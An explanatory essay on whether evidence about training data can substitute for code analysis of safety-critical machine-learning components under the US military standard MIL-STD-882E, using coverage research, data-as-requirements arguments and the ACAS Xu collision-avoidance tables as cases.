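# Training data assurance as a substitute for code-level safety verification

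## Software safety under MIL-STD-882E and what a trained component changes

Data assurance is the activities and evidence that justify confidence in the dataset behind a safety-related machine-learning (ML) component. An ML component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the code that runs it. Engineers make conventional military software safe partly by analysing its requirements, its design and, where a failure could kill, its code. Reading the code is much less useful for an ML component, because the code looks much the same whether the component recognises soldiers or tumours. Some engineers therefore propose using evidence about the training data in place of the missing code evidence. How good a substitute this is depends on the purpose of the code evidence. In the United States, the starting point for understanding that purpose is a military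 standard, MIL-STD-882E.

### From a hazard to a level of rigor

The base text of MIL-STD-882E is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The edition now in force is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard applies to both hardware and software. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) names it as the basis for system safety in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The standard is under revision. Slides archived by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) show that by 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in it, and that an edition F will follow if the responsible bodies agree.

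In the 2012 text, a hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, occupational illness, loss of property or harm to the environment. The standard sorts mishaps into four severity categories by their worst consequence. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal one causes someone to miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one causes no missed workdays.

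For most hazards, engineers combine severity with probability to get a risk. This doesn't work for new software, which lacks the failure history that a brake line has, so the standard's first assessment replaces probability with the software's degree of control. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018), the guide that turns the standard into concrete tasks, takes the same approach to fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine into an accident). It advises analysts to set the failure probability of a software function to one, in effect assuming that it fails, and then examine how the rest of the design handles the failure.

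MIL-STD-882E sorts software into five control categories by its degree of control. Combining the category with mishap severity gives the software criticality index (SwCI), which runs from 1 (most critical) to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
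| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another party must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
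| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then determines the level of rigor (LOR), which is the set of analysis and test tasks that the program must carry out. At SwCI 1, the program must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing. SwCI 2 requires the same tasks except code analysis. SwCI 3 also drops design analysis, and SwCI 4 requires only safety-specific testing. SwCI 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers have judged that the function has no bearing on safety. A low index means that the software needs more analysis and testing, not that its design is poor. A program that does not complete the SwCI 1 tasks must record a high risk.

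The standard itself requires code analysis in only three of the twenty cells, those where software has the most control over the worst outcomes, so a substitute would have to work in those three. In the other seventeen, the lack of code analysis is not a formal obstacle, although an ML component may still be hard to analyse at the level of requirements or design.

The boundary is a little less sharp in practice. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, a September 2025 paper on using a car-industry standard in military programs, observes that MIL-STD-882 gives little definition of specific mitigation strategies, and programs turn to the joint guide for the detail. In the guide, detailed code walkthroughs and code inspections apply only to LOR 1, the level for SwCI 1. But its preferred task list has developers run unit tests and review code against coding standards at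 every level from LOR 4 to LOR 1. Tracing code back to safety requirements starts at LOR 3. Developers therefore still test and review the code of a SwCI 2 component, although code analysis is not a named task at that level.

### A supply vehicle that must stop for soldiers

In a fictional example of the classification, an uncrewed vehicle with one forward-facing camera carries supplies along unpaved tracks between a depot and forward positions. For each image, an ML component returns boxes around any people it finds, each box with a score between 0 and 1. Conventional code commands the brakes if a box with a high enough score lies in the vehicle's path. The component must detect soldiers on foot so that the vehicle brakes for them.

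The hazard is that the vehicle keeps moving towards a soldier whom the camera component has missed. The mishap is a collision, which could kill, so the severity is catastrophic. Nobody rides in the vehicle, no second sensor covers the track, and no remote operator could react in time, so the camera component alone controls whether the vehicle brakes. This puts it in control category 1, which with a catastrophic mishap gives SwCI 1. The work required at that level includes code analysis.

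If the designers add a bumper radar that can stop the vehicle independently of the camera, with enough time to act, the component moves to category 2 but the index stays at 1. To reach SwCI 2, they would need a category 3 design. For instance, the vehicle could be prevented from advancing past a detected obstacle or a doubtful image until a remote operator confirms, with redundant and independent safeguards as backup. Such a design would remove the duty to analyse code, and it may well be the soundest answer because it relies less on the camera. It also makes the vehicle slower and ties up an operator, so programs will be tempted to keep the component in control and look for other evidence. The discussion below assumes the vehicle has a single camera and a SwCI of 1.

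A false detection is also a hazard. If the component detects a soldier who is not there, the vehicle brakes hard and a truck behind may hit it. The program records this hazard separately, with its own severity, which stops the developers from fixing missed detections by making the vehicle brake for everything.

### Training, weights and the three parts of a dataset

The camera component is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, a common form is

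$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k + b).$$

The numbers $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and $b$ are the weights. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as inputs, each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer produces the boxes and scores. A small network has hundreds of neurons, and a practical one may have hundreds of thousands or more.

A training script sets the network's weights, rather than a programmer writing them by hand. The script starts from arbitrary values and runs the network on images paired with labels, which specify the output the network should produce (here, a box around each soldier). It measures how far the network's output is from the label, computes how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights and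 copy them to the vehicle. Running the frozen network on a new image is called inference, and the inference code is conventional software that loads the weights and computes outputs from inputs.

The developers should divide the images into three sets before training begins. They use the training data to set the model's weights, and the internal test data to compare versions, choose settings and decide when to stop training. Because they pick the version that does best on the internal test data, its score there tends to overstate its performance. The finished model should therefore be judged on verification data, which someone else holds and the developers never see. If the developers learn which verification images the component missed and adjust the model accordingly, those images become internal test data. All the images from a single drive should also go into the same set, because neighbouring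 frames are almost identical. If one is used for training and the other for verification, the test measures what the model has memorised rather than how well it handles new images.

Machine-learning practitioners usually call the internal test data the "validation set", which can cause confusion in a safety review. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities define validation as determining that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification as determining that the implementation meets them. A machine-learning validation set does not test whether the requirements are correct and complete.

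### Which code checks keep their value

MIL-STD-882E's 2012 definition of software covers both computer instructions and computer data, so the weights of a trained component are software. A program cannot exclude them from the standard on the grounds that they are numbers and not code. The question is which of the usual checks work on them.

The guide gives a list of questions for code-level analysis of LOR 1 software. Set against the camera component, they divide fairly cleanly.

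| Question for code-level analysis | Conventional code around the network | The weights |
|---|---|---|
| Are timing and sequence correct? | Answerable: does each image get its result before the next one arrives? | No separate question |
| Does the code handle off-nominal inputs? | Answerable for a dropped, frozen or half-written image | Not answerable for fog, dust or an unfamiliar uniform |
| Can shared data become corrupted? | Answerable: can the camera overwrite an image while the network reads it? | Answerable only as "are these the weights we approved?" |
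| Are interfaces with other modules compatible? | Answerable: do box coordinates mean the same to the brake code? | No separate question |
| Do the developers' instructions implement the requirement? | Answerable for the threshold and the brake command | Not answerable by reading |
| Is there unintended functionality? | Answerable, with effort | Not answerable by reading |

All the remaining checks matter. Preprocessing code, which crops, scales and recolours each image before the network receives it, can contain a fatal error that is hard to notice. If the training script stored colours in the order red, green, blue and the vehicle's code delivers blue, green, red, every image reaches the network in false colours. The program does not crash, and the only symptom is a lower detection rate. A reviewer can find this error by comparing the two pieces of code, but not by studying the dataset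 alone.

Training scripts deserve the same review, though they never run on the vehicle. Their timing is mostly irrelevant to safety, but a script that shuffles the images without their labels will train the network on mismatched pairs, and one that silently skips unreadable files may discard most of the night-time images. The closest equivalent in conventional software is an error in the compiler, the tool that translates code into machine instructions. Unlike a compiler error, a faulty training script causes damage that reviewers cannot find by reading the finished product.

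A trained component lacks a traceable connection between requirement and implementation. One LOR 1 task in the guide is to verify that every variable and functional statement in safety-critical code has a predefined behaviour that serves the function's objective. A weight with the value 0.0317 has no predefined behaviour. It contributes a little to detecting soldiers and perhaps trees, but no engineer decided that it should. A requirement such as "detect a soldier who is kneeling" can be traced only as far as the instruction that loads the weights file. Some advocates conclude that the dataset is the real specification, since if kneeling soldiers are represented anywhere, it is in the data.

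### Statement coverage

Testing has the same difficulty as reading. For conventional software, testers measure how much of the program their tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of program statements that run during the tests. Condition/decision coverage also requires every condition and every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) further requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself. The joint guide applies statement coverage at LOR 1 through 3, condition/decision coverage at LOR 1 and 2, and MC/DC only at LOR 1.

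Suppose a vehicle brakes when the output of a single neuron, with two inputs and no constant term, exceeds 1. On the input (3, 1), the weights (1, −1) give max(0, 3 − 1) = 2, and the vehicle brakes. The weights (−1, 1) give max(0, −3 + 1) = 0, and it doesn't. Both cases run the same statement, so a coverage tool would report 100 per cent for each. A full network repeats that statement in a loop, so one forward pass, the computation for a single image, can execute nearly every line of the inference code. Stricter coverage measures are no more useful inside the network, where the only decision is whether a sum exceeds zero. A single image covers both outcomes if it makes one neuron active and leaves another inactive. Because the decision has only one condition, this also satisfies MC/DC.

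*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) measured line coverage of the Python code used to train and test several neural networks. Ten randomly picked test inputs were enough to reach 100 per cent coverage for every network. A tester who reported that figure for the supply vehicle would meet the letter of the coverage task with ten photographs, even if all ten showed an empty track.

Coverage still has its ordinary meaning in the code around the network, which makes real decisions such as whether the box is in the path, whether the score is high enough, and whether the camera has stopped sending images. A program should measure coverage there and report it separately, because a combined figure would make the network look better verified than it is.

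### Neuron coverage as a replacement

The remedy that Pei and colleagues proposed was to count neurons in place of lines. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. For a set of tests $T$, a threshold $t$ and a set of neurons $N$,

$$\text{coverage}(T, t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

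where the outputs of each layer are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons. At a threshold of 0 four of them count as active, and coverage is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.75 only one does, and coverage falls to 0.17. Nothing about the network or the test has changed.

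There was a decent case for neuron coverage. In *DeepXplore*, the same ten inputs that gave full line coverage never gave more than 34 per cent neuron coverage, so the measure at least left room for a tester to do better. It also resembled established measures of code coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage and describes a network version of MC/DC, in which each neuron in one layer must independently affect each neuron in the next. It argues that measures resembling established ones are more likely to be adopted in certification procedures for safety-critical systems. That is probably right about how institutions will behave, but the resemblance is not evidence that the measures find faults.

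How much neuron coverage could be improved depended on the settings. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100 per cent, and reports wrong behaviour in unusual cases after coverage was complete. The gap between 34 per cent and nearly 100 is less surprising given how much the threshold alone changed the result for six neurons. But if a few random images can bring neuron coverage close to its maximum, it has the same weakness as the line coverage it was meant to replace.

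Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the central assumption that tests with higher neuron coverage are better. Using eight networks for recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and steering a car, they generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images. They made the images with adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly so that the network gets it wrong, and added a term that pushed the attacks towards activating more neurons. They then checked whether coverage correlated with finding defects. The correlation was both positive and strong in only 2 of 64 results, and it was negative in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural (the correlation was negative in 44 of 64 results), which matters a good deal for a vehicle that will only meet natural scenes.

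These numbers are limited because the experiment counted successful attacks as defects, and a camera missing a soldier in dust is a different kind of failure. The study measured correlation, and Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation but say they do not consider it useless. Still, other work supports the study's findings. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan and colleagues retrained models on tests from a coverage-driven tool and found that the models' quality did not rise with coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier tools found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, rather than because of coverage.

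Researchers have responded mostly by refining the measure. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys criteria that count the most active neurons in a layer, combinations of neurons, clusters of outputs and paths across layers. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), Yuan and colleagues argued that labelling each neuron's output "covered" or "not covered" discards how the outputs are distributed and how neurons vary together, and they proposed a criterion, NLC, that keeps both. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues then showed in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that NLC violates two principles a coverage measure should respect: adding a test should never lower the score, and the order of the tests should not affect it. An auditor could hardly accept a score that depends on test order. The question remains open, and research has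 since moved on to language models with *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026).

Line coverage has the same weakness as neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found no reliable link between conventional code coverage and defect detection, yet safety standards still rely on it. But safety engineers also use line coverage to find gaps in the requirements and tests. Under the joint guide, when tests miss a line of conventional code, the program resolves the gap with a new requirement or a new test. An engineer can read the line, see that it handles, for example, a brake sensor that returns zero, and write the missing test, or find that no requirement calls for the line and delete it. When tests miss a neuron in the camera component, the engineer has no such line to read. The engineer can find an image that activates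 the neuron, but cannot say which requirement that image tests or whether testing it makes a soldier on the track any safer.

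## The argument that the training data is the specification

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, a short position paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Banks and Ashmore (2019) proposed that training data should fill the gap between an ML component's requirements and its weights. They treat the data as a kind of requirement, which would let safety reviewers apply checks they already know.

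### From requirements to data

The argument starts from how engineers write conventional safety-related software. They set requirements for the whole system, then refine them in steps until a programmer can turn them into code without guessing. A high-level requirement describes what the software must do, and a low-level requirement describes how, often in pseudo-code or a formula. For the supply vehicle, "brake if a box scoring 0.6 or more overlaps the path" is a low-level requirement that a programmer could code directly.

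Engineers do not refine the behaviour of an ML component into low-level requirements (LLR). For example, nobody writes down which arrangements of pixels make a kneeling soldier. If somebody could, Banks and Ashmore think machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety-related job. The training data, together with the learning algorithm and the structure of the network, determines how the component behaves. The data therefore serves the same purpose as LLR do elsewhere, and Banks and Ashmore call it "an abstract form of the LLR". On this argument, reviewers should assure the data as they would assure low-level requirements.

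The argument's weak step is to infer that the training data is a requirement because it determines the network's behaviour. A compiler also helps determine what a program does, and no one calls it a requirement. A requirement states what should happen. Labels do this for the images in the data; a box drawn around a soldier, for example, gives the right output for that image. The data is therefore a requirement for the images it contains. For any other image, it is only one cause of what the network does, and the argument needs a further reason to think the result will be right.

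Banks and Ashmore also limited their scope. They took five principles that earlier researchers had distilled from software safety standards, and judged that current practice could adequately meet only two of them for machine learning. Engineers can still identify safety requirements for the system and demand more confidence where the risk is greater. But they struggle to preserve the intent of requirements during refinement, to show that the implementation satisfies them, and to find hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. The paper addresses only the first of these three problems. This leaves a serious gap for anyone hoping to replace code analysis, because much of its purpose is to address the other two.

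### Seven checks and nine areas of confidence

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, has reviewers verify seven properties of low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore translated these into nine areas where a program needs confidence in its training data. Two of the nine appear twice in the mapping.

| Low-level requirements should be | Areas of confidence in the training data |
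|---|---|
| Compliant with the high-level requirements | The data is sufficient; it addresses normal and robustness behaviours |
| Accurate and consistent | The data is syntactically and semantically correct; it is self-consistent |
| Compatible with the target computer | The data is compatible with the target computer |
| Verifiable | The data is verifiable |
| Conforming to standards | The data conforms to standards |
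| Traceable | The data relates to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| Algorithmically correct | The data relates to the intent of the high-level requirements; it does not contain bias; it is syntactically and semantically correct |

Robustness behaviours are responses to abnormal conditions, such as a failed sensor. Data is syntactically correct if it has the right structure and its values fall within the right ranges, and semantically correct if it means what the engineers think it means. A height of 30 in a field for feet is syntactically correct, but it is semantically wrong if the altimeter recorded metres.

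Every check in the left column is matched to at least one area. Banks and Ashmore take this as a sign that the nine areas are necessary, but not that they are sufficient or complete. They also mention considerations outside the table, including where the data came from, who controls it and whether an investigator could audit it afterwards.

The table is weak support even for the claim that each area is necessary. If an area is necessary, deleting it should leave some check with no entries. That happens for only four of the nine: intent, standards, the target computer and verifiability. Deleting bias, for example, still leaves algorithmic correctness with two entries. That is no reason to drop the bias check, but the case for it has to come from how datasets go wrong, which the paper's worked example shows much better than the table does.

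### Detecting a landing

The example is a fictional system that must detect when a medium-sized uncrewed aircraft has landed on an unprepared strip. Aircraft usually detect landing with a switch on the undercarriage that closes when weight comes onto the wheels, but the rough ground makes a switch impractical. The designers instead feed four measurements into a neural network: vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. The high-level requirement is to classify the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed, and the requirements at the next level down consist of data.

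The engineers record a light aircraft landing on different surfaces and in different conditions. Flights are expensive, and few if any crews will land with deliberately broken sensors, so the recordings are limited. The engineers therefore use a generative tool to produce a larger training dataset from them.

This enlargement causes much of the trouble. Engineers can easily relate a recorded landing to the intent of the requirement, though outliers need a closer look. To do the same for a synthetic landing, they need detailed knowledge of both the aircraft and the tool. If the recorded flights all took place in mild weather, the tool can amplify that bias. A larger dataset may also be no more varied than the original, so to check that the data is sufficient, engineers have to look for conditions with few examples. If they find any, they may have to restrict how the aircraft is used until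 they can collect more data.

For robustness, developers must decide which input failures the training data should represent. Banks and Ashmore consider it reasonable to expect one of the four inputs to fail at a time, so the dataset should include landings where the altimeter reads 100 feet and the other three inputs indicate touchdown. They consider it unreasonable to expect three simultaneous failures.

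Self-consistency can be hard to achieve. On a wet strip, stray reflections can make the laser altimeter read high, and a very smooth touchdown barely registers on the accelerometers. The readings then resemble flight, but the correct label is "landing". Only airspeed remains to distinguish the two, and it changes little at touchdown. If the available inputs cannot separate the classes, data from more flights won't help, and the designers may need another sensor. The example's best support for data assurance is probably that a review of the data can expose a flaw in the system's design before anyone has trained a network, whereas reading the inference code would not reveal it.

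A dataset could still pass every one of these reviews and leave open what the network will do with readings unlike any recorded landing.

### A list of examples and a rule

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had already raised this problem for cars. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers fully specify what a component must do and can check each refinement against the level above. Using a training set in place of a specification breaks this assumption because a training set is necessarily incomplete. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) concluded that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification". A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, but a training set covers only the cases in it, which may not represent the rest and may include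 few of the dangerous ones because those are often rare.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School report for the US Navy, distinguishes two kinds of specification. An extensional specification defines a program by its inputs and outputs, and an intensional one defines it by the rules it must use. A dataset resembles an extensional specification with nearly all of its entries missing. Kroll and Berzins note that no practical dataset can cover every event in an open physical environment, and they ask what a system should be verified against when no explicit specification exists. They count this among the complications for analysis under MIL-STD-882E.

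For example, suppose a vehicle moving at a fixed speed must brake whenever an obstacle is at most 20 metres away. Instead of this rule, the developers have four examples: brake at 5 and 15 metres, and carry on at 25 and 40. The table compares the rule with two other programs that agree with all four examples.

| Program | 2 m | 5 m | 15 m | 18 m | 25 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 20 m or less (the rule) | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake | Carry on | Carry on |
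| Brake at 16 m or less | Brake | Brake | Brake | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Brake only between 4 m and 24 m | Carry on | Brake | Brake | Brake | Carry on | Carry on |

The second program brakes too late, and the third drives into anything closer than 4 metres. All four examples are accurate, consistent and relevant to the requirement, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of them. The dataset fails only on sufficiency, and reviewers cannot judge sufficiency without some idea of the rule the examples are meant to convey. Several different programs can fit the same examples, which is a case of underspecification.

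Training also provides no evidence that the training examples were the right ones. A network's agreement with them shows only that the learning algorithm worked, within the limits of the model.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remains usable without a specification. They gave "highly recommended" methods twice the weight of "recommended" ones.

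| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The second row matters most for substitution. If a dataset counted as a complete specification, it would restore almost all of the testing methods but only about a quarter of the verification methods, because so many of the verification methods require people to understand the implementation. These figures are a rough guide, since they are counts of methods rather than of the faults each method would find, but they suggest that data assurance can support testing far better than it can replace inspection.

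Banks and Ashmore have a partial reply. They never claimed that data is complete, and conventional requirements also have gaps, which is one reason testers measure statement coverage. Salay and colleagues suggested in 2017 that coverage could stand in for completeness, as it does when testers design test sets. The disagreement is therefore narrower than either side's slogans suggest, and is about whether a set of examples with good coverage is enough by itself or needs rules alongside it.

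### Partial rules alongside the data

Salay and Czarnecki would replace ISO 26262's demand for a complete specification with both the strongest partial specification of behaviour that engineers can write and a specification of the dataset. Before writing either, engineers must ask whether they need machine learning at all. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but engineers could replace it with "detect all obstacles within 10 metres", which has one and also covers pedestrians. They should therefore program an obstacle detector with suitable sensors. For the supply vehicle, this advice would favour a programmed obstacle detector, but the vehicle would stop for every bush that leans over the track.

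A partial specification holds for every input but does not settle every output. In the braking case, one partial specification is "if the vehicle brakes at some distance, it also brakes at every shorter distance". This rules out the program that ignores obstacles closer than 4 metres. Together with the four examples, it settles what the vehicle does at every distance except between 15 and 25 metres, and further examples can narrow that interval. By itself, the rule would allow a vehicle that never brakes, which the examples rule out.

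Salay and Czarnecki suggest sufficient or necessary conditions for pedestrians. One sufficient condition is that an object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing. This misses a person in a wheelchair or a soldier lying prone. One necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, though the limit in the 2017 paper was 9 feet. The difference is harmless in an illustration, but in a real program somebody would have to choose the number and defend it.

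Other partial specifications describe how the output should respond to a change in the input. If $F$ is the component, $g$ a change to the image and $g'$ a change to the output, then

$$F(g(I)) = g'(F(I)) \quad \text{for every image } I.$$

This property is called an equivariant. If $g'$ does not change the output, it is an invariant. For example, adding snow to an image should not change whether the image contains a pedestrian. The supply vehicle's component returns boxes, so shifting an image 10 pixels to the right should shift each box 10 pixels to the right. Engineers can use such properties to generate new training examples from old ones, test the finished model, or reject suspicious outputs while the vehicle is running.

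These properties must be used carefully. A large enough shift moves the soldier out of the frame, and enough snow hides the soldier completely. Using the height limit as a filter is risky because it could delete a correct detection of a soldier carrying a tall antenna. Salay and Czarnecki also describe a safer use, in which a simple programmed rule treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian whenever the network's confidence is low. A more basic difficulty is that "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem and suggest specification languages closer to the image, such as a wire-frame model of the body.

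The dataset specification has to ensure that the data covers the range of possible inputs and represents higher-risk inputs better. In 2017, Salay and colleagues thought it unlikely that more or better training data could by itself bring the error rate low enough for the most critical functions, and they also called for fault tolerance, such as redundant recognisers with different models and training sets.

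Dstl's later work also gives data a smaller role. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments under a Dstl contract, including one for a sensor with an ML component. Adequate data is part of the argument about how developers built the sensor. Real and simulated trials provide separate evidence, and another template covers a safety monitor around the component. Assessors using the templates must also record and respond to "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail, and an incomplete training set would be an obvious one.

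### High-level or low-level requirements

Those who accept that data is some kind of requirement rarely agree on which kind. DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those from which programmers can write source code without further information. A dataset alone does not meet this definition, because two teams with the same labelled images will produce different networks if they choose different architectures or learning rates.

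*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) replaces low-level requirements and software architecture with a package containing the training dataset, the network architecture and the learning configuration, including random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware used for training. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) similarly suggests that the data and the model's structure, parameters and training settings could count as detailed requirements. On this view, checking only the data covers only part of the low-level requirements.

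Aravantinos and Diehl proposed an intermediate document that divides a broad requirement such as "recognise obstacles in an urban context" into finer situations, like roundabouts and one-way streets, so that engineers can trace each image to one of them. They published the paper with the anonymous reviews from a safety conference that had rejected it. One reviewer objected that the proposal gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its high-level requirements. The objection is fair, and it applies to any scheme that checks only the data. Tracing an image to a requirement justifies including it in the dataset but doesn't show how the network will respond to it.

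Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, treated the trained model as the low-level requirements. In their workflow, training takes place before software development begins, and programmers then implement the finished network, whose arithmetic is simple enough to code almost directly. This fits the DO-178C definition well, but it also turns the untraceable weights into requirements. The workflow avoids this problem by covering only Level D, the lowest DO-178C level at which a failure has any effect on safety. The objectives for low-level requirements apply only at Level C and above.

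A year later, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) classed the datasets for a Level C system as high-level requirements because, they argued, the datasets directly define how the system behaves. The datasets then need checks for accuracy, consistency and compliance with the requirements above them, and people can do all of these checks on images and labels.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, treat the test data as the specification of requirements and the training data as the specification of the design. The developer and customer would have to agree on the test data at the start, with a mix of conditions that reflects actual operation, whereas common practice is to divide one pool of data into training and test sets. The training data becomes a means of meeting the requirements, and developers can add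 to it when they find weak points in the model. For the supply vehicle, this would make the verification data the first thing to assure. The idea has considerable merit because a labelled test image specifies the correct output independently of what the network learned. However, the test data is still a finite list, so the incompleteness objection still applies.

Whether a program treats its training data as high-level or low-level requirements matters under MIL-STD-882E because SwCI 1 calls for analysis of requirements, design and code. If the data are high-level requirements, the program must still explain its design to reviewers. If they are low-level requirements, the program needs written requirements for the data to comply with, and evidence that the trained network complies with the data. The choice changes which documents reviewers compare, but the program must still show that the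 network behaves correctly, and SwCI 1 has no exemption like the one at Level D.

### When the data lists every case

The incompleteness objection does not apply if the dataset contains every input that the component can receive, with the right answer for each. The table behind ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, comes close. The system's horizontal logic gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers computed the logic in advance by optimisation and stored it as a table of scores for the five advisories. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million grid points and seven variables, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Even after engineers had thinned the original by a factor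 of 180, the table needed over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. A neural network trained on it needed 2.4 megabytes.

Training here compresses the table into a network. Developers don't need separate verification data, because the training data already includes every row of the table and the goal is to memorise it. Reviewers can also compare the network with the table at every point. This check is useful because training on complete data does not guarantee that the network will match the table. With an ordinary error measure, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent by penalising errors more heavily when they could change the advisory.

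A "safety net" corrects the remaining errors. Engineers find every grid point where the network disagrees with the table, store the correct answers in a small extra table, and have the system consult it before using the network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems for simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical logic. In the best configurations, the networks were right for at least 97 per cent of the data and the extra table corrected the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal logic and over ten times smaller for vertical. Christensen and colleagues draw on an earlier certification argument in which the table is the formal specification, so exact agreement with it amounts to exhaustive verification against the requirements. Data evidence can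 replace reading the weights in this case because engineers have checked every output.

The guarantee covers only points on the grid, and real measurements usually fall between them. The original table handles this by using the nearest grid point. A program could round its measurements the same way before they reach the network, which would extend the guarantee to every measurement within the grid's range. An earlier version of the safety net instead used formal verification to check whole regions between grid values, but only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds.

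Agreement with the table is also different from safety. In simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues found that their network outperformed the table on most measures because it smoothed out artefacts of the grid. Departures from the table can also be dangerous. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) bases the conclusion in its title on closed-loop verification, which follows the aircraft through a whole sequence of advisories. Even if a network matched the table exactly, its safety would still depend on the table and on the assumptions about aircraft behaviour used to compute it.

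A complete table also weakens the case for using a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compress the tables exactly, using diagrams that represent the logic as a series of yes-or-no decisions. The researchers argue that neural approximations introduce errors and complicate verification. This supports the advice to use machine learning only where no complete specification exists, but it also means that engineers have the least need for a network in the cases where data works best as a specification.

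Most components are far from this case. The landing detector has four numerical inputs, and at 100 levels each they make 100 million combinations, slightly fewer than the number of points in the ACAS Xu grid. Engineers could list them all but could not give the correct answer for each, because they cannot calculate whether a given height, airspeed and pair of accelerations belong to an aircraft that has landed. On a wet strip, the same readings might come from an aircraft in the air or one on the ground. For the supply vehicle's camera, engineers could not even list the inputs. An image of just 27 black-or-white pixels has about 134 million possible versions, and 27 pixels are far too few to show a soldier.

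## From a hazard to requirements on the dataset

Except in rare cases like the ACAS Xu table, a dataset contains only a small selection of the inputs that a component could receive, so a reviewer will ask why the developers chose these inputs and not others. Safety engineers answer by deriving a safety requirement on the whole system from a hazard, then a requirement on the ML component, and then dataset requirements, which are checkable statements of what the dataset must contain or satisfy. Finally, they provide evidence that the dataset meets these requirements.

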